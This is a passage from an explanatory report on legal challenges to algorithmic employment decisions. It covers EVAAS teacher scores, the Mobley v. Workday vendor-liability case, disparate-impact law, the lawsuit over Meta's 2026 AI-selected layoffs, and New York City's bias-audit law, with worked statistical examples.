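Other districts have mostly kept such models, according to Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues' *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models* (2023). The state of Texas uses EVAAS to check how districts select teachers for extra pay.

### A wrong score and a score nobody can contest

Judge Smith distinguished two ways a score can be wrong. SAS may have miscalculated it because of a data error or a fault in the code, or the score may be correctly calculated but misrepresent how well the person teaches. The procedural claim covered only miscalculation.

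Ana Ruiz's score could have either problem. If it included a pupil from another class, that would be a data error. Houston gave teachers a list of the pupils linked to them, so she might well spot the wrong name, but she couldn't work out how much it had changed her score or get the district to correct it. If two of her pupils were ill, SAS would still have calculated the score as it intended, and full access to the software would only let her confirm the result. To contest that score, Ruiz would need a hearing that considered whether it was a fair measure of her work.

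An accurate score can still violate due process, because neither the teacher nor the district can show that it is accurate. An employer could satisfy this part of the ruling by publishing every detail of its model, even if the model is bad. Publishing the formula alone wouldn't be enough. SAS's white paper sets out its equations at length, but the weights depend on other pupils' records, which a teacher can't see.

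### Why the ruling doesn't reach private employers

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts only states and public bodies that act for them, such as school districts, so a private school could buy the same secret score and dismiss teachers based on it without violating the amendment.

Most private employees in the United States also lack the property interest that the Houston claim depended on, because their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Even public employees have only limited protection. In another Tennessee case, a court held that teachers had no property interest in a performance bonus, so a district there could use a score that nobody can check to decide who gets one.

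Maria Keller, the support engineer left off a promotion list, works for a private firm, so she couldn't use the Houston teachers' argument. She would need a contract or statute that gave her rights against the firm, such as a law against discrimination or, in Europe, a law that gives her a right to an explanation.

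## Mobley v. Workday and the liability of software vendors

US discrimination law covers private employers, many of which now screen applicants with software from another company. Courts haven't settled whether that company is also liable if the software discriminates. In the leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday in 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software. The judge has ruled that applicants can sue a vendor as an "agent" of the employers, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

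### Derek Mobley's applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarises his allegations that he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday, and had been unsuccessful every time. One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that no person had read his application.

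Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and could infer his race and age from details such as his college and his 1995 graduation. He also alleges that the personality tests some employers required tend to screen out people with depression. In a 2025 brief, Workday denied that it designs or grades such tests. The plaintiffs say the company trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

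The number of applications Mobley submitted is uncertain. His first complaint put it at 80 to 100, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), but Workday says he testified that he could document or recall only 20.

Even 100 rejections are weak evidence of discrimination on their own. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million job offers, about 8 for every 100 applications. If each of Mobley's 100 applications had an 8% chance, the probability of getting no offers would be about 1 in 4,000. But if he applied for more competitive jobs, with a 3% chance each, it would be about 1 in 20. A weak résumé could also have lowered his chances everywhere, without any bias in the software.

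### From "employment agency" to "agent"

Mobley filed a charge in June 2021 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws. The EEOC dismissed the charge in November 2022, and three months later he sued Workday under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

These laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Law and the Workplace (2024) reported that the court dismissed that complaint in January 2024 for lack of supporting facts but let him amend it. His amended complaint also argued that Workday was an agent of the employers or an indirect employer.

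On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory for good. An employment agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, but Mobley had found the jobs himself. She accepted the agent theory, so she didn't need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make a plausible claim.

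The agent theory rests on four premises. Workday made some of these replies in 2024 and others in later filings.

| Premise | Workday's reply |
|---|---|
| The laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so an agent can be liable itself. | The word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Otherwise the separate term "employment agency" would be redundant. |
| A company becomes an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function, such as hiring, to it. | Workday sells an off-the-shelf product, as Microsoft does with Word. It doesn't perform a service on customers' behalf. |
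| Rejecting applicants or recommending whom to interview is part of hiring, even when a program does it. | The software doesn't recommend or screen candidates. Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. |
| Workday's customers delegated this function to its software. | Customers can turn off or ignore the AI features and review every application. Automatic rejections follow conditions the customer chose, such as refusing to relocate. |

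Judge Lin held that Workday raised its argument about the word "agent" too late and that the argument was wrong anyway. Workday relied on an appeals court ruling that individual supervisors aren't personally liable for discrimination. The appeals court reasoned that Congress wanted to spare defendants with limited resources and that employers already control their supervisors. Neither reason applies to a large vendor. The term "employment agency" also keeps a meaning separate from "agent", because finding candidates differs from rejecting them.

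On delegation, the judge cited a case about a company that administered retirement benefits and allegedly used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. An appeals court held the company liable as an agent because the employer had given it responsibility for benefits. The court did not consider whether people or machines did the calculations.

Judge Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly took part in that decision by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Workday advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" on its website.

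She also saw a gap in the law that agent liability would fill. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know for a claim of intentional discrimination to succeed, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

This example has limited bearing on Mobley's own case, because Judge Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. His remaining federal claims are for disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing what its software does. For these claims, the agent theory helps applicants mainly by letting them sue one vendor. Otherwise, someone who applied to 100 companies might have to bring 100 cases, each with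 too little data to show a pattern.

The 2024 ruling did not decide whether customers had in fact delegated decisions to Workday. A tool that only ranks applicants falls somewhere between a spreadsheet and software that rejects them automatically. If recruiters never read past the top of the list, a low rank has the same effect as a rejection, but recruiters at different employers may use the list differently.

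### The age-discrimination collective

On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified Mobley's age claim as a collective action, which let him invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join. Preliminary certification only means that possible members receive notice, and they take part only if they opt in. The standard is low, roughly that the members' claimed similarity is plausible.

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, covers people who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". Judge Lin defines applicants as denied if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

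One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin thought a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation, but left the parties to discuss where to set the cutoff.

Workday argued that the applicants had too little in common. All four people who had joined Mobley by then admitted applying for jobs they weren't qualified for, and one had been hired by Target through Workday. Judge Lin replied that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which someone can suffer without being the best candidate. Qualifications could still affect who receives damages.

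Workday also objected to the size of the group. The figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications comes from its brief, which extrapolated it from Mobley's estimate of 266 million applications and 24 million offers in 2023. In a declaration filed with the brief, however, the figure is more than 1.1 billion applications received between 2020 and 2024, including successful ones. Both figures count applications rather than people, and one person can apply hundreds of times. Neither shows how many applications the AI features scored.

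The deadline for joining the case was 7 March 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Workday's latest filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

### California law and the dispute over evidence

In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs, a federal claim of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday responded that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Lin rejected that argument on 6 March 2026. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* calls Workday's arguments "sketchy", but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled for employers on the same question. Judge Lin later refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July, so the issue could come up on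 appeal after a final judgment.

The March ruling also sent the California claims back for amendment, because the plaintiffs hadn't connected them to the state. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its tools from its California headquarters. On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin let these claims proceed, even for applicants who live outside California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so applicants don't have to prove first that the employer is liable.

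The June ruling also let a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer argue that the tools can infer illness from medical leave. Judge Lin struck out two additions the plaintiffs had no permission to make: a claim of bias against an Asian American applicant, and the argument that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same procedures for its own hiring. She was still assessing allegations, not evidence about the software.

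Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its technology looks only at job qualifications, and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs sought bias-testing data, but a magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results. A vendor can therefore say publicly that it tests for bias without necessarily having to show plaintiffs the data.

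On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. It argues that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday points out that the plaintiffs report rejection or no response from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

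That comparison proves little, because most applications fail everywhere. It would be better to test whether the gap in success between older and younger applicants is wider at employers that used the features. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and that their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. If so, the age claim has a serious weakness, although Judge Lin had earlier suggested using graduation years to estimate age. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

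### The disparate-impact test

Congress wrote the test for disparate impact into Title VII, the federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, in 1991. It has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

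Suppose an employer uses a performance predictor to score 500 men and 500 women, and interviews 150 of the men and 90 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the impact ratio for women is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6. Under federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of disproportionate harm, and with this many applicants, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. An applicant who sues must still show that the predictor, rather than a separate rule about qualifications, caused the gap.

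The employer might respond with a study showing that people with higher scores do better at the job. The applicant could then propose another predictor that is nearly as accurate but has an impact ratio of 0.9. The two sides would probably argue about how much accuracy the employer should have to give up. Li and colleagues tested two models on past applications, and choosing between them involves a similar trade-off between diversity and estimated hire rate.

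So far, Mobley has only had to make the first step plausible. Judge Lin ruled that the number and timing of his rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, were enough. At trial, the plaintiffs would need statistics on how applicants from different groups fared.

Age claims follow a different test that is easier for employers to meet. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson*, a 2005 Supreme Court decision that Workday cites, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age. The practice doesn't have to be a business necessity, and applicants can't win just by identifying a less harmful alternative. The 15,000 people joined a federal age claim, so this test would apply to it.

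### Validating a predictor against ratings

Employers often show that a predictor is job-related by correlating its scores with supervisors' ratings. Critics object that this is circular when the ratings are biased, because a predictor that has learned the bias will match the ratings better.

Suppose a firm has 400 men and 400 women, and half of each group perform well. Managers give high ratings to all 200 men who perform well but to only 160 of the 200 women who do, and they give everyone else low ratings. A tool that gave every man a high score and every woman a low one would have no correlation with performance but a correlation of 0.10 with the ratings. With 800 employees, that correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. An employer could hardly defend such a tool, but a predictor that uses proxies for sex could gain part of its correlation with ratings in the same way.

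An analyst can detect this problem by checking the predictor separately for men and women. The useless tool gives everyone of the same sex the same score, so it can't predict anything within either group. This check, like training separate models for men and women, is less effective if managers mainly marked down part-time women.

Employers can reply that ratings are often the only record of performance they have, and the evidence on rater bias is mixed. Validation against ratings is circular only to the extent that the predictor and the ratings share a bias.

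The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, allow employers to use supervisors' ratings but warn that subjective evaluations can be biased. Under the Guidelines, employers should develop rating methods and instructions to raters carefully, and check every performance measure for factors that would unfairly change a group's scores. Bias is a particular concern when measured performance differs significantly between groups. The financial firm that Bohnet and colleagues studied had such a difference between its Black and White US employees, so it would need to investigate its ratings before using them to validate a predictor. But the Guidelines don't explain how a firm with no independent measure of output could show that its ratings are fair.

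The Supreme Court had already rejected a poor validation study in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The company compared employees' test scores with supervisors' rankings of them, but gave the supervisors such a vague standard that nobody could tell what they were judging.

These rules matter most for classifiers trained on appraisals. Workday's tools may not be trained this way, since comparing a résumé with a job posting doesn't require ratings.

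### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2024, the EEOC filed a brief in Mobley's case supporting the argument that vendors can be liable, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Federal policy has since turned against disparate-impact claims. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directs the EEOC to take all "appropriate action" to eliminate these claims from its enforcement work. The agency's enforcement plan now prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

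In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the framework in the Uniform Guidelines is inconsistent with Title VII. According to Husch Blackwell, the department considers selection procedures "presumptively job-related". This would largely remove the employer's burden at the second step of the test, because an applicant would have to overcome the presumption. Former EEOC leaders object that the department relied heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

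The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations on 31 July 2026, though NT Lakis notes that the effect on private employers is limited. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines. National Law Review reports that the agency aims to take final action in November 2026 and have the change take effect in January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

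In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers list their staff by sex, race and ethnicity (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). These reports cover employees, not rejected applicants, so they can't prove that a screening tool is biased, but they can reveal a workforce that needs a closer look.

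None of these measures repeals the disparate-impact test, because it is part of Title VII and only Congress can change the statute. Applicants can still sue after the EEOC closes their charge, as Mobley did. States can enforce their own laws regardless of federal policy, and some states and cities have adopted rules specifically for software used in hiring. Littler, a law firm that advises employers, says disparate-impact claims remain available under both federal and state law.

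Applicants lose the help of a federal agency with the power to investigate employers. Private plaintiffs need lawyers who can pursue a case for years, and usually can't get an employer's records until they have sued. They also depend on those lawyers doing the work well. In January 2026, Judge Lin told Mobley's lawyers that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", Law360 reported.

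## The lawsuit over Meta's 2026 layoffs

Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company over its layoffs in July 2026, whereas Mobley and the others suing Workday are job applicants. The employees allege that Meta used AI systems to choose whom to lay off, and that these systems treated medical and parental leave as low productivity. Meta says people made the decisions. The judge refused to halt the layoffs but didn't settle whether the allegations are true.

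### What the employees allege

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. The people it chose lost access to its systems on 20 May but stayed on the payroll until at least 22 July. Twenty-six employees sued anonymously on 13 July in a federal court in California. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*, the suit appears to be the first against a major US technology company over the use of AI in layoffs.

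The plaintiffs allege that Meta did not rely on "managers who knew the work", in a passage quoted in ITPro's *Meta used a constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems to target workers*. They say it used several AI systems to score, rank and select people. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists them:

- a productivity score drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and e-mails
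- dashboards of each employee's AI token usage (tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, so the count shows how much someone uses AI tools)
- AI-assisted performance reviews
- Metamate, an internal chatbot, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents

The plaintiffs argue that someone on leave, or someone whose disability reduces their output, can't accumulate many of these scores. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, report that about half of the plaintiffs had taken leave for pregnancy or caregiving. Eight were women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four were men who had taken parental leave. Another man says his manager warned him that taking medical leave would put him on the layoff list. If true, the warning would be evidence against a person at Meta, regardless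 of what the software did.

The complaint contains 21 claims under federal and state law. The Family and Medical Leave Act forbids employers to count protected leave as a "negative factor" in any employment decision, as Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains. The plaintiffs also sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, and they bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave than men.

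Ortutay and Olson report that all 26 plaintiffs took protected leave, but Carlton Fields's description of the group also includes people who only requested leave or who asked for a disability accommodation. Someone who never took leave can't have lost points for being away, so any such plaintiff would need a different explanation for being selected for layoff.

### How leave lowers a cumulative score

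Suppose a system gives employees 100 points for an ordinary week's activity. An employee who works for 26 weeks earns 2,600 points. A colleague who works at the same pace but spends 12 of those weeks on parental leave earns 1,400 points, or 54% as many.

The leave also changes the ranking. A third employee who earns only 60 points a week but is never away finishes with 1,560 points, ahead of the colleague who took leave. If the employer cuts from the bottom of the list, it will lay off the more productive of the two first.

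This can happen without any manager being prejudiced. The system records activity correctly, and the error comes from treating the total as a measure of performance. The attendance formula at TVRI, the Indonesian broadcaster, could have had the same effect on a woman returning from maternity leave.

The plaintiffs say Meta's systems kept running while they were on vacation or protected leave, and that this lowered their scores. They haven't shown how Meta calculated the scores, or whether it used totals.

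### What dividing by weeks worked repairs

The obvious correction is to divide each total by the number of weeks the person worked. The first two employees then both score 100 and the third scores 60, which is the right order if a week's activity is a fair measure of a week's work.

The calculation needs accurate leave records, and a manager who sees them might hold the leave against someone. An employer could reduce that risk by having the personnel department make the correction and give managers only the adjusted score.

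Weeks can also be too coarse a unit. Maria Keller, the support engineer on a 28-hour contract, would earn only 70 points a week at the same hourly pace as a colleague who earns 100 in 40 hours. Someone who takes medical leave one day a week has the same problem. Dividing by hours worked would fix both cases.

Even after this correction, a long absence can lower an employee's average, because people often need time to get back to their usual pace when colleagues have taken over their projects. Suppose the parent in the example earns 60 points a week for the first four weeks back and 100 a week for the other ten. The total is 1,240, an average of about 89 over the 14 weeks. The employer could leave out the first weeks after a return, but that would make the record even shorter.

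A short record is less reliable. Suppose an employee's weekly scores vary by chance around 100, with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the average is then 5.9 points over 26 weeks and 8.0 points over 14 weeks. If the employer lays off everyone who averages below 90, this employee has about a 4% chance of falling below the line by chance with 26 weeks of data, and about an 11% chance with 14 weeks. A shorter record also makes an unusually high average more likely, but that doesn't protect the employee when the employer selects only from the bottom. Shrinkage, which SAS used for teachers with few pupils, would reduce the difference by pulling scores based on short records closer to the overall average.

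If AI use is growing quickly, average token counts also understate the usage of employees who go on leave partway through the period. Suppose a typical employee's weekly usage score rises steadily from 50 to 150 over 26 weeks, for an average of 100. Someone who used AI as much as everyone else but went on leave after week 14 would average only 76 over the weeks they worked, because they missed the later weeks, when usage was highest. To correct for this, the employer would have to compare each person with colleagues over the same weeks.

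Adjusting scores for time worked will not help some disabled employees. A programmer with a hand injury, for example, might work all 26 weeks but dictate instead of typing. A system that counts keystrokes might give her only 70 points a week for work as good as anyone's. Dividing by weeks or hours would not remove this disadvantage, and someone has to look at the work itself to see that the score is wrong. The plaintiffs argue that the law required Meta to review employees individually, taking account of leave and accommodations.

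### Meta's reply that people decided

Meta told the court that business leaders chose whom to lay off. Sellers reports that the company submitted a declaration from Linh Doan, a director in its personnel department. Doan said the criteria were job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. According to Doan, no AI made a selection decision, and Meta did not select any plaintiff because of leave or disability.

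| Question | The plaintiffs | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the people to lay off? | AI systems scored, ranked and selected them | Business leaders chose them |
| Did AI usage count? | Yes, through the dashboards and in performance reviews | No, neither for the layoffs nor for performance reviews |
| Did leave count against people? | Yes, because scores fell during leave | No |

The two sides agree that Meta laid off about 8,000 people, including the 26. They disagree about every question in the table, and neither account has yet been tested in a full exchange of evidence. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's advice to employers, notes that the lawsuit proves nothing so far.

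If the leaders never saw the activity scores or anything derived from them, the plaintiffs' main theory fails. But a statement that people decided doesn't show what information they had. It would be true whether a leader approved a ranked list or ignored the list and interviewed every manager.

Past performance ratings are the most important item on Doan's list for this dispute. If reviews depended partly on how much employees used AI, as the plaintiffs say and Meta denies, low usage during leave could have lowered the ratings that leaders saw. Leave could also lower ratings without software. A manager looking back over half a year may remember that one engineer finished two projects and another finished one, but forget that the second was away for 12 weeks. The Family and Medical Leave Act's rule would still apply, since it covers decisions made by people.

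### What a reviewer would need

The most basic thing a person needs to correct a misleading score is time. Suppose a director has two working days to choose 20 of 200 employees for layoff. Even if the director does nothing else, that leaves less than five minutes per employee, which is enough to read a score and a rating but not to find out why they are low.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the score, such as dates of leave, accommodations and an account of the work from someone who saw it. A performance rating adds little if the manager was looking at the same score when giving it. Some Houston teachers complained that principals were changing observation ratings to match EVAAS scores.

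Finally, the reviewer must be able to disagree without too much difficulty. If the director has to name exactly 20 people, taking one person off the list means adding another. If the director also has to justify every change in writing, but can leave the list alone without explanation, they have a strong reason to accept it.

Evidence from other personnel decisions suggests that managers give scores some weight but don't always follow them. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study overruled the job test only some of the time. At the financial firm Bohnet and colleagues studied, managers' ratings were only slightly closer to employees' self-ratings when managers could see them. But a self-rating probably carries less authority than a number from the company's own software.

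Overruling a score doesn't always improve the decision. Managers who often made exceptions to the job test hired people who left sooner, but they were relying on their general impressions of applicants. A reviewer who knows that a score counted 12 weeks of leave as inactivity has a much better reason to overrule it, because they are correcting a specific error.

An employer could measure how much a score influences its reviewers by showing the same 100 old personnel files to two groups of them, with high scores attached for one group and low scores for the other. If the reviewers chose 10% of the employees for layoff when the scores were high and 30% when they were low, the scores alone would account for the 20-point difference. This would be more informative than asking reviewers whether they had used their own judgement, since people may not notice how much a number has influenced them.

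### Reviews that a language model helps to write

AI could also have been used earlier in the process, when managers wrote the reviews. The plaintiffs list AI-assisted performance reviews among the systems they blame. Managers at other companies, such as JPMorgan Chase, may already use AI to help write reviews.

Leave can distort such a draft much as it distorts a total. Suppose a manager asks a language model to summarise an employee's messages and documents from the past 26 weeks. If the employee was away for 12 of them, the model has about half as much material. Unless the manager explains the absence to the model, the draft may describe a smaller contribution, and a written description can't be corrected by dividing by weeks worked, as a total can.

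The studies of language models and résumés give some reason to check for differences by race and sex too, although they did not test performance reviews and their findings conflicted on the direction of bias. The gendered descriptions that widened the salary gap in Keita and colleagues' study could matter even more in appraisals, because a review consists largely of descriptions of the employee, which a later reader may turn into a rating.

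These results don't show which group a model would favor when it drafts a review. The model would usually have far more information about the person's work than a résumé contains, so the name might matter less. An employer can find out by giving its model the same notes under different names and comparing the drafts and any suggested ratings. A second test could keep the name fixed and add 12 weeks of leave to the notes. Both tests should use the same prompt that managers use.

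### Why the judge did not stop the layoffs

The plaintiffs had signed agreements to settle workplace disputes by arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. They had already begun arbitration when they sued, as Black (2026) reported in *Wave of the Future*. The agreements still allowed them to seek temporary court orders, so they asked the court only to keep them employed until the arbitrators ruled.

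Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order on 17 July. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits" but had not met the higher standard of showing that they were likely to win.

The employees also had to show that they would suffer irreparable harm. Their lawyer, Barbara Cowan, told Judge Orrick there was "no do-over" for giving birth or bonding with a new baby. Meta's lawyer, Erin Connell, replied that the employees were losing Meta's subsidy for their health insurance, not the coverage itself, and could recover the money if they won. Orrick agreed with Meta that compensation could make up for lost insurance, leave and shares.

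Orrick was less sure about four plaintiffs who hold work visas that Meta sponsors. They would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. He thought this harm was probably irreparable and ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected the four.

The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty was a lack of evidence. Orrick wrote that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", according to Wiessner's Reuters analysis, *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*. Because the plaintiffs had nothing to rebut Meta's account, Orrick considered himself bound to accept it at that stage. Their lawyers said Meta holds nearly all the relevant information and asked current and former employees to come forward.

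Orrick had left open the possibility of a longer-lasting order if better evidence emerged. At a hearing on 24 August, he said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get one because the evidence so far did not persuade him that they would probably win. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that Orrick thought arbitration was probably the better place for their claims, and that they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs there.

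### What arbitration can reveal

Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit. It is also confidential, and each Meta employee has to bring a separate case. Christine Webber, a lawyer for employees in other cases, told Wiessner that a worker who proves a system discriminates can't share the finding with colleagues. The applicants suing Workday never signed an arbitration agreement with the company, so they don't face this obstacle.

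The 26 plaintiffs all took or sought leave or an accommodation, so their cases alone can't show whether such people were more likely than others to be among the 8,000 laid off. Suppose Meta had 80,000 employees and 10% of them had taken protected leave in the previous two years. If leave made no difference, about 800 of the 8,000 people laid off would have taken it. If 1,200 of them had taken leave, Meta would have laid off 15% of those who took leave and 9.4% of everyone else. That gap would be far too large to be due to chance, but an auditor would still have to check whether people who took leave were more likely to work in departments that Meta was cutting anyway.

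An auditor with access to Meta's records could also test the alleged mechanism. System logs might record whether the leaders, or the managers who wrote the reviews, had opened the dashboards before they decided. If they had, the auditor could recalculate the scores without the weeks of leave and see whether any of the 26 would have ranked high enough to keep their jobs. If nobody had used the scores at any stage, the auditor would need to examine the performance ratings instead.

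## New York City's audit law and the European Union's AI Act

The Meta employees could ask an arbitrator for an independent audit, but only after the company had selected them for layoff. New York City and the European Union have passed laws that require some checks before an employer relies on such a system. New York's Local Law 144 makes employers publish how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. The EU's AI Act covers more decisions and makes developers examine their training data, but its main rules for employment systems won't apply until December 2027.

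### What Local Law 144 covers

New York's city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify the people it assesses.

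New York City's law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

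If Maria Keller's employer were in New York and based its promotion list 40% on the classifier's prediction and 60% on her manager's recommendation, the classifier would not need an audit. If the firm instead gave the manager's and a colleague's recommendations 30% each, the prediction would have more weight than any other criterion and the classifier would need an audit, even though its influence on the list hadn't changed.

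Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, describes the law as covering tools that screen "candidates for employment or employees for promotion", which leaves out dismissal. An employer that needs an audit to use a classifier for promotions could use the same classifier for layoffs without an audit. The law would therefore not cover the allegations against Meta, even for staff in New York.

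The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. It could show no disparities even for a tool that rejected most applicants over 40, as Derek Mobley alleges Workday's tools do.

### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67, below the 0.8 set by the federal four-fifths guideline.

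Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the city has confirmed that the law doesn't require employers to act on the audit results. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though an applicant could use the figure as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

The ratio is also a poor measure of whether the tool judges people correctly. The table shows three invented classifiers, each applied to 100 men and 100 women.

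| | Perform well (men / women) | Selected (men / women) | Impact ratio | Good performers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies biased ratings | 50 / 50 | 50 / 40 | 0.80 | 10 women |
| Copies more heavily biased ratings | 40 / 60 | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 20 women |
| Selects exactly the good performers | 30 / 20 | 30 / 20 | 0.67 | None |

The first classifier, which perfectly copies managers' ratings in the earlier example, just meets the guideline. The second has a perfect ratio because the managers' bias happened to cancel out the women's better performance. The third falls below the guideline even though it makes no mistakes. An employer using it might still defend it in court by showing that it is job-related, the second step of the disparate-impact test.

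The ratio is still useful. Like demographic parity, it doesn't depend on the ratings, and an employer that sees a ratio of 0.67 has good reason to find out why. But a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the ratings were fair.

### Choices that change the result

Many tools score people instead of selecting them, and the city's rules for these tools compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap at the top of the list, where employers usually choose. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 140 men and 60 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

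An audit's result also depends on which data the employer includes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI, points out that New York City's law lets employers leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose this. Suppose a tool selected 30% of men and 20% of women in one year, and 30% and 27% in the next, with equal numbers of applicants. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.78 for both years together, but 0.90 if the first year is left out. A careful reader of the audit could notice the omission but couldn't calculate the ratio for both years.

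According to the same paper, the rules leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report difficulties with data requirements, data reliability, the inclusion of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software for these audits, so they have both direct experience of auditing and a commercial interest in it.

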